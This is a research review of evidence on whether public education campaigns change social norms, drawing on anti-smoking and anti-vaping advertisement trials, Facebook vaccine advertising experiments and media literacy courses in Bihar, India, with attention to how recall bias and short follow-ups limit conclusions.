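# Do public education campaigns change norms around risky technologies? The evidence, and what it means for communicating AI risk

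## Campaigns, norms and how a change is measured

A public education campaign is an organized effort to change what many people know, believe or do, through advertising, lessons or events. Governments and charities have run them for decades against smoking, drunk driving, careless use of the internet and false information, and organizations worried about artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun their own. Some campaigns only need to pass on a fact, such as a helpline number. Others have the harder task of making a risky use of a technology socially unacceptable, so that people avoid it even when they see no advertisements. There are hundreds of evaluations of campaigns, but many did not measure whether the campaign made a behavior less acceptable or whether that change lasted after the funding ended.

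### Norms and attitudes

A man at a party has had four beers, and his car is parked outside. His personal attitude is what he himself thinks of driving home after drinking. The descriptive norm is what he believes other people do, which might be that most of his friends would drive. The injunctive norm is what he believes they approve or disapprove of. A social norm against drunk driving exists in his circle if its members share a rule that drinkers do not drive, and follow it partly because they think the others follow it and expect them to.

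Norms about what people do are easily confused with norms about what people approve of, because people usually approve of what they usually do. The psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) argued in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* that the two should be kept separate because they motivate people for different reasons. People follow what most others do because it is evidence of what is sensible, and they follow what others approve of because they expect praise or blame. The two can also conflict, as when nearly everyone condemns a habit that many people have.

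In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Bicchieri (2014) uses similar elements to define a social norm more strictly. People must have "empirical expectations" (I believe enough people in my group conform) and "normative expectations" (I believe enough of them think I ought to conform, and may punish me if I don't). They must also prefer to conform only while they hold both expectations, which Bicchieri calls a conditional preference. Someone who would never drive after drinking, even in a town where everybody did, is following a moral rule rather than a social norm, while someone who refrains only because of a police checkpoint is responding to the law. An observer would see the same behaviour in all these cases, so a fall in drunk driving does not by itself show that a norm has changed.

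A change in personal attitudes does not show that a norm has changed either. Bicchieri predicts that people will do what they think their group expects, even when it conflicts with their own beliefs, and cites social psychology research in which personal beliefs often fail to predict behavior. In the extreme case, most members of a group privately dislike a norm but keep complying because each takes the others' compliance for approval. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Campaigners can try to correct it by publishing what people really think, but people must believe the figures and also believe that others will act on them. A guest who learns that most of his friends secretly disapprove of drunk driving may still expect them to laugh when he asks for a taxi.

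The same theory suggests why changing a norm may have a lasting effect. Expectations can sustain themselves, because people conform when they expect others to, and seeing others conform confirms the expectation. Persuasion alone has no such reinforcement. Hill, Lo and colleagues observe in *How Quickly We Forget* that scholars seldom test how long the effects of mass communication last, and typically find rapid decay when they do. The effects of a campaign that shifted a norm could therefore in principle outlast its advertisements, while those of a campaign that only persuaded individuals probably would not. Here, a durable norm is one that still holds a year or more after the campaign has stopped. Few evaluations run long enough to apply this demanding standard.

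### From advertisement to behavior

Campaigners usually rely on a chain of events. A person sees an advertisement against drunk driving (exposure) and remembers it (recall). The person comes to believe that drunk driving is more dangerous (belief) and that friends now disapprove of it (perceived norm). The next weekend, the person leaves the car at home (behavior), and later supports a lower legal alcohol limit for drivers (support for rules). Some people drop out at each step, so a campaign that reaches millions may change the behavior of only a small fraction of them.

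Researchers have standard questions for most of these links. To measure recall, they may ask whether someone has recently seen any advertisements from a named agency, or play the advertisement and ask whether it looks familiar. *The Validity of Impressions as a Media Dose Metric*, a 2024 study of an anti-tobacco campaign in California, used both methods. To measure the descriptive norm, researchers can take a questionnaire about the respondent's own drinking and reword it to ask about other people's. *An exploratory cluster randomised trial of a university halls of residence* did this with students in Wales and added a separate scale for the injunctive norm, which most earlier studies had left out.

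Few evaluations measure every step between a campaign's reach and its final outcome. *A Model of Social Media Effects in Public Health Communication Campaigns* (Kite, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 health campaigns that used social media and sorted their measurements into six steps, from reach to the final outcome. No campaign measured all six, and 56 measured only one or two. For 42 of them, the furthest step measured was engagement, such as likes, shares and comments. More than half collected no data that could show whether the campaign had met its objective.

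Researchers measure perceived norms less often than any other link between a campaign and behavior. In *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns to Reduce Alcohol Consumption and Harm*, Young, Lewis and colleagues (2018) reviewed 24 studies of alcohol campaigns. Of these, 17 measured recall or awareness, 13 measured drinking and only one measured perceived norms. That study found that viewers felt more social pressure to limit their drinking, but the reviewers rated its quality as weak. The gap has not closed since. In *Social media–based interventions to prevent adolescent nicotine use*, Melber, Engel and colleagues (2026) mapped 18 studies. The outcomes they list include knowledge, risk perception, intentions and willingness to share a message, but no norms.

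The chain is also too simple. Hornik and Yanovitzky (2003), in *Using Theory to Design Evaluations of Communication Campaigns*, note that a campaign can also work through institutions, or through conversation that reaches people who never saw it. Their example of the institutional route is news coverage of drunk driving in the United States. Coverage had little direct connection with what individuals believed, but more coverage preceded new laws, and the laws preceded a fall in drunk driving. An evaluator who measured only individual beliefs would have concluded that the coverage had failed.

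Effects can also appear late. In one anti-smoking program that Hornik and Yanovitzky describe, some children received school lessons and a media campaign, while others received only the lessons. In grades four to six, the two groups differed by 0.6 percentage points in weekly smoking. By grades ten to twelve, two years after the program had ended, 16.5% of the first group smoked weekly, compared with 24.1% of the second. A null result in the first year is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But campaigners can use this argument to excuse almost any null result, so it should be considered only when someone has measured the effects again later.

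### How a campaign could backfire

A campaign backfires, or has a boomerang effect, when it has the opposite effect to the one intended. Evaluators of the US National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, for example, found signs that it had moved some young people toward marijuana. A campaign could backfire in at least four ways, and a study can miss any of them if the researchers ask the wrong question.

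Reactance is resistance to a message because it feels like a threat to one's freedom. When a government agency tells teenagers never to do something, they may want to do it more, or at least want to be seen ignoring the advice. Engagement counts can hide this reaction. Kite and colleagues found that campaigners treat every kind of engagement as good, so a thousand people sharing a video to mock it would count as a success.

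A warning can also make the behavior look common. An advertisement that laments how many young people drive drunk presents drunk driving as normal for young people, whether or not it is. This can push those who already abstain toward the behavior. The descriptive norm can outweigh even a rule that almost everyone endorses. When Cialdini and colleagues left handbills on windshields in a parking garage, 41% of drivers threw them on the ground where there was already litter, compared with 11% where the floor was clean.

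Distraction is a less dramatic problem. Attention and political effort are limited, so a campaign about one danger may draw them away from another that does more damage. Drivers might be proud of staying sober and still read their phones at the wheel. To detect this, researchers have to ask about risks the campaign didn't mention.

Finally, lessons about false information may make people believe everything less, including accurate reporting. The lessons are meant to improve discernment, which is the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones. Measuring discernment requires a test with both true and false headlines, because a student who has learned to doubt everything will get a perfect score on a test with only false ones.

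### Study designs

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the message, so if the groups later differ by more than luck would produce, the message must be the cause. Such trials give the best evidence that an advertisement can have an effect. But they are usually short and unrealistic, because people watch at a researcher's request and answer questions minutes later. All five randomized experiments in the review by Melber and colleagues ran online with short observation periods, and some lost many of their participants before the end. Norms are harder to study this way because a norm belongs to a group, and showing a video to one student doesn't change what that student's friends do or expect. Researchers can randomize whole schools or towns, but that is expensive, and with only a handful of towns, chance differences between them can easily outweigh the message's effect.

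In a cohort survey, researchers follow the same people over several years and compare changes in those who saw more of a campaign with changes in those who saw less. This method shows how people respond in ordinary life and can detect slow effects. Its main weakness is that researchers don't control who sees the campaign. Heavy television viewers see more advertisements and may differ from other people in many ways that also affect smoking or drinking. Some participants also drop out, and those who do are rarely a random selection.

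Other researchers compare areas by dose, the amount of campaign material each area received. The advertising trade measures dose in gross rating points, the percentage of an audience reached multiplied by the average number of viewings. If 80% of a city's teenagers see an advertisement five times each, the city has received 400 points. This method doesn't rely on people remembering what they saw. But campaigners choose where to spend, often where the problem is worst, and a state that buys many advertisements may also be raising its cigarette tax that year.

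The cheapest design is the before-and-after series, in which researchers measure something repeatedly before and after a campaign and look for a break in the trend. Its weakness is that other events in the same period can also shift the trend. Young and colleagues describe an Australian campaign about alcohol and cancer, after which the share of women who said they were likely to cut down rose from 17% to 30%. But drinkers who were aware of the campaign were no more likely to intend to cut down than drinkers who were not. These figures are consistent with something else having caused the rise, and also with the message having spread by word of mouth to women who never saw the advertisements.

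### The recall problem

Many evaluators run no trial and have no record of how much of the campaign reached people. They ask people whether they remember the campaign, then compare those who do with those who don't. Invented numbers make the problem with this comparison easiest to see.

Suppose 1,000 young drivers all see the same advertisement against drunk driving equally often, and it has no effect. 400 of them go to parties most weekends, and 40% of this group drove after drinking last month. The other 600 seldom go out, and 5% of them drove after drinking. Because the advertisement is about the party-goers' lives, 75% of them remember it, compared with 30% of the others.

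| | Remember the advertisement | Do not remember it |
|---|---|---|
| Party-goers | 300, of whom 120 drove after drinking | 100, of whom 40 did |
| Others | 180, of whom 9 did | 420, of whom 21 did |
| All | 480, of whom 129 did (27%) | 520, of whom 61 did (12%) |

Drunk driving is more than twice as common among those who remember the advertisement, and a careless analyst would conclude that it had backfired. If instead 25% of the party-goers and 70% of the others remembered it, the two percentages would change places, and the same useless advertisement would appear to have cut drunk driving by more than half. An analyst who knew who went to parties could compare people within each group and find no difference, but traits that nobody thought to ask about would still bias the result.

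In real campaigns too, people who recall the message may already differ from those who don't. *Getting the Message Across*, a study of an Australian obesity campaign called Measure-Up, found that people who could not recall the campaign had a lower body mass index and ate less fast food than those who could. This is probably because the campaign was not aimed at the healthier group, who had paid it little attention.

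Vavreck (2008), in *The Exaggerated Effects of Advertising on Turnout*, measured how much self-reports can distort estimates of an advertisement's effect. Before the 2002 US elections, a random subset of about 1,500 people saw an advertisement on their own televisions urging them to vote. Vavreck estimated its effect once from the random assignment and verified voting, and again from what people said they remembered seeing and doing. The estimate based on memory was much larger.

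Memory is also unreliable. In *Manipulated vs. Measured*, Jerit, Barabas and colleagues (2015) gave some undergraduates a news story about job growth and asked participants about it roughly two days later. A third of those who had read it said they recalled nothing on the subject, while 57% of those who had not read it said they recalled something. Some of that 57% may have been right, since half of the participants got a version of the question that covered anything they had seen in the past few days. That explanation doesn't apply to an American alcohol campaign in the review by Young and colleagues, where 39% of people outside the campaign area said they had seen at least one of its advertisements. If such errors are random, they mix people who saw a campaign with people who didn't, which makes a real effect look smaller than it is.

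Recall can still show whether a campaign's advertisements reached people. *Validating Self-Reported Ad Recall as a Measure of Exposure to Digital Advertising* used tracking software to identify people who had been shown online advertisements from truth, a US anti-tobacco campaign, and found that they were more likely to report having seen them. In *Effects of Multiple Exposures and Ad-Skipping Behavior on Recall of Health Messages*, an experiment on YouTube, each complete viewing doubled the odds of recall, while skipped advertisements did not increase them. Recall is a poor guide to the advertisements' effects, however, because people who watch an advertisement about smoking to the end may already have differed in their views on smoking from people who skip it. Estimates of effect are more reliable when researchers recorded behavior before the campaign began or measured exposure from advertising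 records instead of memory.

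## Randomized tests of warning advertisements

Randomized trials avoid the recall problem. Researchers have run several on advertisements from The Real Cost, a national campaign by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that warns teenagers about smoking and vaping.

### A three-week trial of vaping advertisements

*Impact of Vaping Prevention Advertisements on US Adolescents* reports a trial by Noar, Gottfredson and colleagues, who recruited 1,514 Americans aged 13 to 17 from online survey panels in late 2021. To qualify, a teenager had to answer something other than "definitely not" to at least one of five questions about being open to vaping. The researchers randomly assigned each teenager to one of three groups. One group watched three 30-second Real Cost advertisements about toxic chemicals and lung damage, and another watched three about nicotine addiction. The control group watched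 three neutral videos in which a narrator read out text about vaping products and how companies make them. Each group watched its three videos once a week for three weeks and took the final survey a week after the last viewing.

The main outcome was susceptibility, the average of three questions about openness to vaping, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes). At the end, the teenagers who had seen either set of warnings scored 0.21 points lower than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.32). A difference of that size would result if about one teenager in five moved down one point on every question and the rest did not change.

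| When measured | Real Cost groups | Control group | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the first viewing | 2.38 | 2.75 | 0.37 |
| One week later, before the second viewing | 2.58 | 2.70 | 0.15 |
| Two weeks later, before the third viewing | 2.39 | 2.57 | 0.20 |
| Three weeks later, at the end | 2.18 | 2.36 | 0.21 |

(The gaps come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from simple subtraction.)

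More than half of the initial effect disappeared within a week. The gap then widened slightly as the viewings continued, from 0.15 to 0.21, but that change could be due to chance. Susceptibility also fell by 0.39 points in the control group, nearly twice the effect of the warnings. People chosen for a high score on one day tend to score lower on another, and teenagers who answer the same questions about vaping every week may start to guess which answers the researchers want. Without a comparison group, an evaluator might have attributed this fall to the facts about manufacturing that the control group heard.

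The two themes worked about equally well. The health advertisements did slightly better just after the first viewing, but the difference was gone a week later. Susceptibility to smoking was also 0.21 points lower at the end, so the warnings did not push teenagers toward cigarettes. That had been a worry because a teenager who hears only about the dangers of vaping might decide that smoking is safer. Kowitt (2023) tested a single viewing with 623 adolescents and found that advertisements against smoking also made attitudes toward vaping more negative. The vaping advertisements in that experiment provoked no more reactance than neutral videos did.

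The trial by Noar and colleagues found some evidence of a change in behavior. In the last week of the trial, teenagers who had seen the warnings reported vaping on an average of 1.92 days, compared with 2.14 days in the control group. The reduction estimated by the model was 18%, but the confidence interval was wide (2% to 31%), and this was one of many secondary outcomes, all self-reported.

The sample was also unusual. Three quarters of the participants were boys, and 64% had a father with a master's degree or a doctorate. Two thirds had vaped in the past month, so the trial is better evidence about weakening an existing habit than about preventing teenagers from starting. The effect varied by race. Among white teenagers, who made up 71% of the sample, the gap at the end was only 0.08 points and could have been zero, while among the others it was 0.39 points. The researchers had not predicted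 this difference, and it may not hold up in another sample, but it makes the average of 0.21 an unreliable guide to what the same advertisements would do elsewhere.

### Which reactions explain the effect

Members of the same team later looked for the reactions that linked the advertisements to lower susceptibility. In *Understanding Potential Mechanisms of Vaping Prevention Messages*, Kieu, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a mediation analysis on 1,348 of the teenagers. For each reaction, they estimated how much the advertisements changed it and how strongly it was associated with susceptibility, then multiplied the two numbers. For example, if the advertisements raised fear by 0.5 points, and each point of fear was associated with 0.2 points less susceptibility, the estimated effect through fear would be a 0.1-point reduction in susceptibility.

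The largest path, at 0.16, was through personal attitudes toward vaping. Beliefs about health damage came next at 0.08, followed by injunctive norms and negative emotions at 0.05 each, beliefs about addiction at 0.04, and thinking about the message at 0.03. The paths add up to about twice the total effect in the main trial, so they probably overlap and can't be treated as separate shares of it.

The result for injunctive norms is rare randomized evidence that a warning can shift a perceived norm. Teenagers who saw the advertisements became more likely to think that people important to them disapproved of vaping, and those who thought so were less open to it. The evidence that perceived disapproval made them less open to vaping is weaker, because only exposure to the advertisements was randomized. A teenager who has lost interest in vaping for other reasons may assume that her friends feel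 the same way.

Her friends had not taken part in the trial. Noar and colleagues found no difference between the groups on a scale of social interactions at any of the four surveys, so there is no sign that the advertisements started conversations. Kieu and colleagues report no reactions about how many other teenagers vape. In Bicchieri's terms, the advertisements slightly changed some teenagers' normative expectations, but the trial gives no evidence about their empirical expectations.

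### Advertisements that people can ignore

Noar and colleagues paid participants up to $35 and showed them the videos one after another. Other researchers have found similar effects under similar conditions. *Effectiveness of vaping prevention campaign messages on cognitive and behaviorally proximal outcomes* (Sumengen, Adekeye and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 randomized trials of anti-vaping messages and pooled the results of six. The messages lowered susceptibility to vaping by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary), while their effect on intentions to vape was smaller and could have been zero. The evidence base is thinner than it looks because the review counts the trial by Noar and colleagues and its mediation analysis as two studies, so its total of 11,235 participants includes more than a thousand teenagers twice.

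In two trials in the review, people could overlook the message, and the results were much weaker. Evans and colleagues (2024) placed 15-second advertisements from the truth campaign in the social media feeds of young adults, aiming for between 4 and 32 showings per person. Intentions to vape fell among current vapers but not in the sample as a whole. People assigned to see the advertisements did not report seeing them significantly more often than people who were not. Sutfin and colleagues (2024) put warnings on gas pumps, doors and coolers at gas stations and convenience stores. Only 32% of the young people surveyed had noticed them, and knowledge, attitudes and intentions changed no more there than at stores without warnings.

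By far the largest test of advertising in ordinary feeds was about COVID-19 vaccines, so its messages encouraged a behavior instead of warning against one. *Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 819 randomized experiments that 174 public health organizations ran on Facebook and Instagram between December 2020 and November 2021. The campaigns cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. When an advertisement won the automatic auction for a place in someone's feed, the software randomly showed it or held it back. The platform could then send people in either group a survey question 4 to 48 hours later.

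On average, the advertisements raised the share of positive answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a base of 55.7%. About one person in 180 gave a different answer because of the campaign. Across 2.1 billion people, that is roughly 11.6 million, at a cost of $3.41 per changed answer.

| What the question asked about | Experiments | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how to get a vaccine | 94 | 1.23 |
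| Approval by people whose opinion the user values | 107 | 0.81 |
| Vaccine safety | 218 | 0.62 |
| Vaccine effectiveness | 64 | 0.45 (not significant) |
| Importance of vaccination | 237 | 0.43 |
| Trust in the advertiser | 59 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Willingness to get vaccinated | 40 | 0.10 (not significant) |

The advertisements were best at teaching people a fact, which is also the easiest thing for a campaign to do. Answers to the question about other people's approval, which measures an injunctive norm, changed more than answers to most of the other questions. This is stronger evidence than the mediation analysis that advertising can change what people think others approve of, because it comes directly from random assignment in 107 experiments. But the change was less than one percentage point, and nobody checked whether it lasted beyond two days.

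Athey and colleagues also estimate that each additional vaccination cost $5.68, a figure that calls for more caution. Because they had no record of who got vaccinated, they compared US counties, found that each additional positive answer in a county was associated with about 0.6 additional vaccinations, and assumed that answers changed by advertising would follow the same pattern. But people in a county with many positive answers may have held those views for years, while someone who gives a more positive answer a day after seeing an advertisement may never book an appointment. The advertisements had no detectable effect on willingness to get vaccinated, the survey question closest to behavior. With only 40 experiments, the true effect on willingness could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of about 0.9, so the data neither support the cost estimate nor rule it out.

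The experiments were not perfectly random either. People who scrolled past an advertisement without seeing it were not surveyed, but similar people in the control group could be. Athey and colleagues adjusted for differences in how active people were on the platform. When they dropped the adjustments that relied on Meta's predictions, the average effect fell to 0.44 points. One of the four authors worked for Meta, which owns both platforms. However, selective publication can't explain the result, because the data included nearly every relevant experiment.

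A health agency that ran only one of these experiments would have learned little, because the average experiment had 1,861 responses and could reliably detect only changes of about six points or more, roughly ten times the typical effect. Of the 819 experiments, 99 passed a lenient test of statistical significance, but about 82 would have passed by chance even if no advertisement had worked. Agencies that expanded campaigns with "significant" results would therefore often have expanded ones whose results were due to chance.

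Relative to the ordinary spread of answers, nine compulsory viewings in the vaping trial by Noar and colleagues had nearly twenty times the effect of the average vaccine campaign. Some of that difference must come from the subject, the audience and the questions. Vaccination was also particularly hard to promote. Athey and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,892 commercial advertising experiments in which purchase intentions rose by about 10% of their starting level, compared with 1% for the vaccine campaigns. Even so, a campaign will probably have a smaller effect than a test in which people had to watch.

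### Why these trials say little about norms

Trials that require participants to watch an advertisement can identify bad ones before an agency spends millions on airtime. A message that fails to persuade people who watch all of it is unlikely to do better in a crowded feed, and a trial can also detect reactance or a shift toward cigarettes. But these trials don't test whether people would notice the advertisement and keep watching, and a real campaign loses most of its audience at that stage.

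The bigger problem for norms is that the trials randomized individuals rather than groups of friends. If a teenager in the vaping trial persuaded a friend to stop vaping, the trial would not measure that effect. In the Facebook experiments, a person who saw an advertisement and then persuaded a friend in the control group would make the measured effect smaller. Trials of this kind can therefore miss the person-to-person spread that turns many private opinions into a norm. They can also overstate the effect, because a newly perceived norm may fade once people spend time with friends who never saw the advertisement.

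Few researchers have followed participants for longer than a week or two. Villanti, Wackowski and colleagues did for *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs* (2022). In 2020, they randomly assigned 569 young adults in Vermont to view eight images with messages about vaping or eight about sun safety, and surveyed them again a month later. Those who saw the vaping messages said the messages had made an impression, but their beliefs, perceptions of harm and behavior did not differ from the control group's. They could have seen the images for as little as 40 seconds in total, so this is weak evidence that a real campaign would not work. But it is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask viewers whether a message affected them.

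Newer studies have done little to fill the gap. The trial database Syfrah lists a test of vaping prevention videos with 3,500 participants, but its follow-up comes after about two weeks and measures only whether people remember the videos. In *How does removing menthol tobacco product displays at point-of-sale*, Wong, Setodji and colleagues (2025) measured both descriptive and injunctive norms among adolescents, but they studied the effect of removing menthol displays from a store and tested no warnings. For The Real Cost itself, the longer-term evidence comes from national surveys. MacMonegle, Zarndt and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of "the real cost" on e-cigarette initiation*, link greater exposure to less initiation, but exposure was not randomly assigned.

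### Trials with whole communities

When researchers assign a campaign to a whole community, friends see the same advertisements, and the trial can last for years. But the evidence from such trials is old and poor. *Can mass media campaigns deter young people from starting to smoke?*, a review that the health research organization Cochrane last updated in 2017, covers eight studies of anti-smoking campaigns for people under 25. Seven were controlled trials, not all of them randomized, and one was a before-and-after series. Three of the eight found that a campaign reduced smoking, and the other five detected no effect. The reviewers judged every study to be at high risk of bias and rated the certainty of the evidence very low.

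The three successful campaigns tended to be long and intense. They ran for at least three years, and the reviewers describe between 167 and 350 television and radio spots across several channels. In two of the three, the researchers were testing what media added to school lessons. Some of the campaigns with no detectable effect were also long or intense, and eight studies are too few to tell whether length and intensity contributed to the successes.

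The Community Preventive Services Task Force, an official US panel, was much more confident. In the CDC Community Guide's *Reducing Tobacco Use Initiation*, it found "strong evidence" that media campaigns reduce tobacco use among adolescents. In the five studies with comparable figures, use was a median of 2.4 percentage points lower after two to five years, with a range from almost nothing to 9.5 points. However, the panel's recommendation covers campaigns combined with higher tobacco prices, school lessons and other community programs. It is much more useful to a government that plans to do all of these things than to an organization that can only afford advertisements, because a price rise could account for a good part of the fall. The same problem affects the most durable result for adults. Bala, Strzeszynski and Topor-Madry (2017), in *Mass media interventions for smoking cessation in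 adults*, report that a Massachusetts program showed benefits up to eight years after its campaign, but this was a statewide tobacco control program that did more than run advertisements.

The University of Vermont program, which Hornik and Yanovitzky used to show how late an effect can appear, avoids this problem better than most because both groups received the school lessons. According to The Health Project's *University of Vermont Smoking Prevention Program* (2015), the difference that remained between the groups two years after the four-year media campaign was specific to cigarettes. If the children in the campaign communities had been more cautious by nature, they would probably have differed in other habits too.

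A durable norm against smoking would produce this pattern, but so would the addictiveness of nicotine. A child who doesn't start smoking during a campaign is less likely to be addicted at 17, whatever her friends think of cigarettes by then. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have had to ask the older students what they believed their classmates did and approved of, and then check whether children too young to have seen the campaign had come to hold the same beliefs.

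## Classroom and field trials of media literacy

Media literacy lessons teach people to judge whether a piece of news or advice is reliable. Many governments have added them to school programs since 2016, but until recently almost all randomized trials tested much shorter lessons, such as a list of tips, a four-minute video or an hour of training. The first large trial of a full course took place in Bihar, India's poorest state. It avoids one weakness of the advertising trials because the researchers randomized whole villages and students learned together in class.

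### A four-month course in Bihar

Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *Countering Misinformation Early*. With the help of a state agency, they enrolled 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages before randomly assigning each village to one of two courses. Students in about half the villages took lessons on false health information, and the rest took conversational English. Both courses had four 90-minute sessions over about 14 weeks and led to a government certificate, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from extra attention or effort.

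The first session covered what false information is and the harm it can do, and the second covered bias in the news and in students' own thinking. In the third, students practiced checking a source and deciding whether to share a message. In the last, they acted out a family dinner at which a parent repeats a false claim and the child has to respond. On average, students attended three of the four sessions. The researchers' comparison included everyone who had enrolled, even those who did not attend, so their estimates probably understate the effect on students who attended.

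After the course, interviewers visited 12,008 of the students and asked them to rate eight health claims, half of them true. Only two of the eight had come up in class. Some of the false claims were popular; in the control group, 55% believed that exorcism can cure snake bites.

| Outcome | Soon after the course | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Telling true health claims from false ones | 0.32 | 0.26 |
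| Telling true political claims from false ones | – | 0.31 |
| Sharing true claims rather than false ones | 0.21 | – |
| Trusting reliable sources over unreliable ones | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Preferring scientific medicine | 0.21 | – |
| Parents telling true health claims from false ones | – | 0.27 |

(Differences from the control group, in standard deviations. A dash means that the researchers give no figure.)

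Amar and colleagues estimate that the program moved the median student from the 50th to the 61st percentile of the control group, a large effect for this field. The sharing result is weaker evidence than the others because it is based on what students said they would share, and only 11.5% of them owned a phone.

For the later survey, interviewers phoned 2,059 of the students. The effect on judging health claims had shrunk by less than a fifth, but the effect on trust in sources had halved. Students also judged political claims that had gone viral during India's 2024 general election. The course had avoided politics because the government was a partner, so these claims tested whether students could apply the lessons to a new subject. They did at least as well on the political claims as on the health claims.

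The parents' result is harder to interpret because, surprisingly, they improved as much as their children without attending any lessons. The lessons could have reached them through the summaries and assignments students brought home, and through homework that involved talking to their families. But students and parents also answered the questions by phone from the same homes, and some may have discussed them. The researchers found no reliable change in parents on any other outcome.

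Better teaching could also account for part of the effect, because the course's teachers included journalists and fact-checkers, while a local consultant recruited the English teachers separately. The program cost about $4.84 per student. Amar and colleagues estimate that it could cost less than $1 with existing public school teachers, but nobody has tested that version. The researchers had avoided using those teachers because many were overburdened and often absent.

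### Whether the course changed a norm

The researchers wanted to change norms as well as skills. Amar and colleagues write in an earlier draft that the lessons were meant to shift what students consider acceptable to say, believe and share among people they know. They expected government backing and respected local teachers to help, since people often look to authorities to learn what others will approve of.

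However, the researchers did not measure a norm in either sense, because they did not ask students what their classmates do or would approve of. The closest they came was four questions about whether students would correct a friend who shared something false, whether they would share it themselves, how important they thought checking was, and how often they had checked something in the past two months. These questions cover students' own attitudes, intentions and behavior.

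Students who took the course were less willing to pass on a friend's false claim, and Amar and colleagues interpret this as a change in norms. It could just as well be a change in personal attitudes. Each village had 20 to 25 students enrolled, so the researchers could have asked each student how many classmates would pass on a false claim, then compared the guesses with the classmates' own answers.

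Students became no more willing to correct a friend, which the researchers attribute to a culture that discourages confrontation. This is also evidence against a new norm, because anyone who passed on a rumor had no more reason than before to expect criticism from friends.

The researchers also let students enter a lottery for a subscription to either a serious newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and volunteer as "truth ambassadors" who would dispel rumors during a crisis. The course had no overall effect on these choices. Boys seemed to respond more than girls, but that difference could be due to chance. Even if the course did create a norm, four months is too short to show that it would last.

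### An hour of training during an election

One of the same researchers had earlier tried a shorter lesson with adults in Gaya, a city in Bihar (Badrinathan 2021, *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*). The trial took place in May 2019, during a general election, and included 1,224 people who had their own phones and used WhatsApp, the messaging service through which much of India's political misinformation spreads.

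Interviewers visited each person at home for 45 to 60 minutes. They showed the training group how to trace the origin of a photograph and use a fact-checking website, then explained why four viral political stories were false. For half of this group, the four stories favored the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), and for the other half they hurt it. The control group learned about plastic pollution. About two weeks later, after people had voted but before they knew who had won, interviewers asked them to judge 14 new stories, 12 of them false.

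The training did not make people better at spotting false stories on average. With about 800 people trained and 406 in the control group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.17 standard deviations or more. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the later school trial, but it could easily have missed a small benefit.

The average also masks a difference between BJP supporters and other people. Six of the false stories favored the BJP. Badrinathan's 2020 working paper reports that training led people who did not support the party to identify 0.277 more of these stories, but led BJP supporters to identify 0.135 fewer, equivalent to about one supporter in seven wrongly accepting one more story. The effect did not differ significantly between the two groups on stories that hurt the BJP, but most of those were believed by fewer than 10% of people,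 so training could not have helped much.

Badrinathan attributes the split to motivated reasoning, in which people judge a claim by whether it suits their side. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treat this "myside bias" as separate from the ability to tell true from false and from the general readiness to believe. A lesson could therefore improve someone's ability to tell true from false and still make their judgments more partisan. But this result comes from one subgroup in one trial, and Badrinathan notes that American studies have found little evidence of such backfire and that the result needs further testing.

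### Tips that take a few minutes

Schools can't teach most adults, so technology companies have tried much briefer instruction. In April 2017, Facebook showed "Tips to Spot False News" to users in 14 countries. One tip is to be skeptical of headlines, because shocking claims that sound unbelievable are probably false. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested versions of these tips in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*. Participants read the tips in a survey and then rated headlines.

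Among 4,907 Americans, the tips reduced the share of false headlines that people believed from 32% to 24%. Belief in headlines from mainstream news sources fell from 57% to 55%. On a four-point accuracy scale, the gap between the ratings of mainstream and false headlines grew by 0.146 points, or about a quarter. When the researchers surveyed the same people again, typically 20 days later, only about a third of that gain (0.050 points) remained, whereas the Bihar students kept most of theirs for four months.

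The tips did less in India. In an online sample of 3,273 people, most of them college graduates, belief in false headlines fell from 49% to 44% and belief in true ones from 63% to 60%. A few weeks later, the researchers found no effect, but fewer than half of the participants took the second survey, so a small effect may have gone undetected. In a mostly rural part of northern India, interviewers read the tips aloud to a representative sample of 3,744 people. Only 11% of them used WhatsApp, and the tips had no detectable effect even at first.

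Guess and colleagues also had records of some Americans' web browsing. The tips produced no measurable change in visits to false news sites, mainstream news sites or fact-checking sites. The researchers did not ask whether participants thought their friends checked what they shared, so the study does not show whether the tips changed norms.

### Why the results in Bihar differed

The school trial and the election trial took place in the same state, but they differed in so many ways that nobody can isolate one cause. The remaining evidence makes some explanations more likely than others.

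Amar and colleagues chose adolescents partly because they expected adults to have firmer political identities and resist correction. Age may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. If the result for parents is sound, adults in Bihar can also learn to recognize false health claims, at least when the claims don't involve their political party.

Lesson length is a more plausible explanation for why the election trial found no average benefit. The school course offered six hours of teaching, compared with at most one hour in Gaya. Students in the school trial seemed to need at least two sessions to show any effects and three to show most of them. But keen students attend more sessions, so comparing students by attendance has the same flaw as comparing people who remember an advertisement with people who don't.

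Reviews disagree about whether longer lessons work better. *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation*, a 2024 review by the research consortium Democratic Erosion that predates the school trial's publication, concluded that intensive lessons are not necessarily better than light ones. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 49 experiments, found larger effects for lessons with several sessions. Both reviews compare studies that also differ in their audiences and teaching methods. But the rural Indians who heard Facebook's tips didn't benefit either, even though nobody had debunked their party's stories. Lessons too short for people with little experience of online news would explain both null results.

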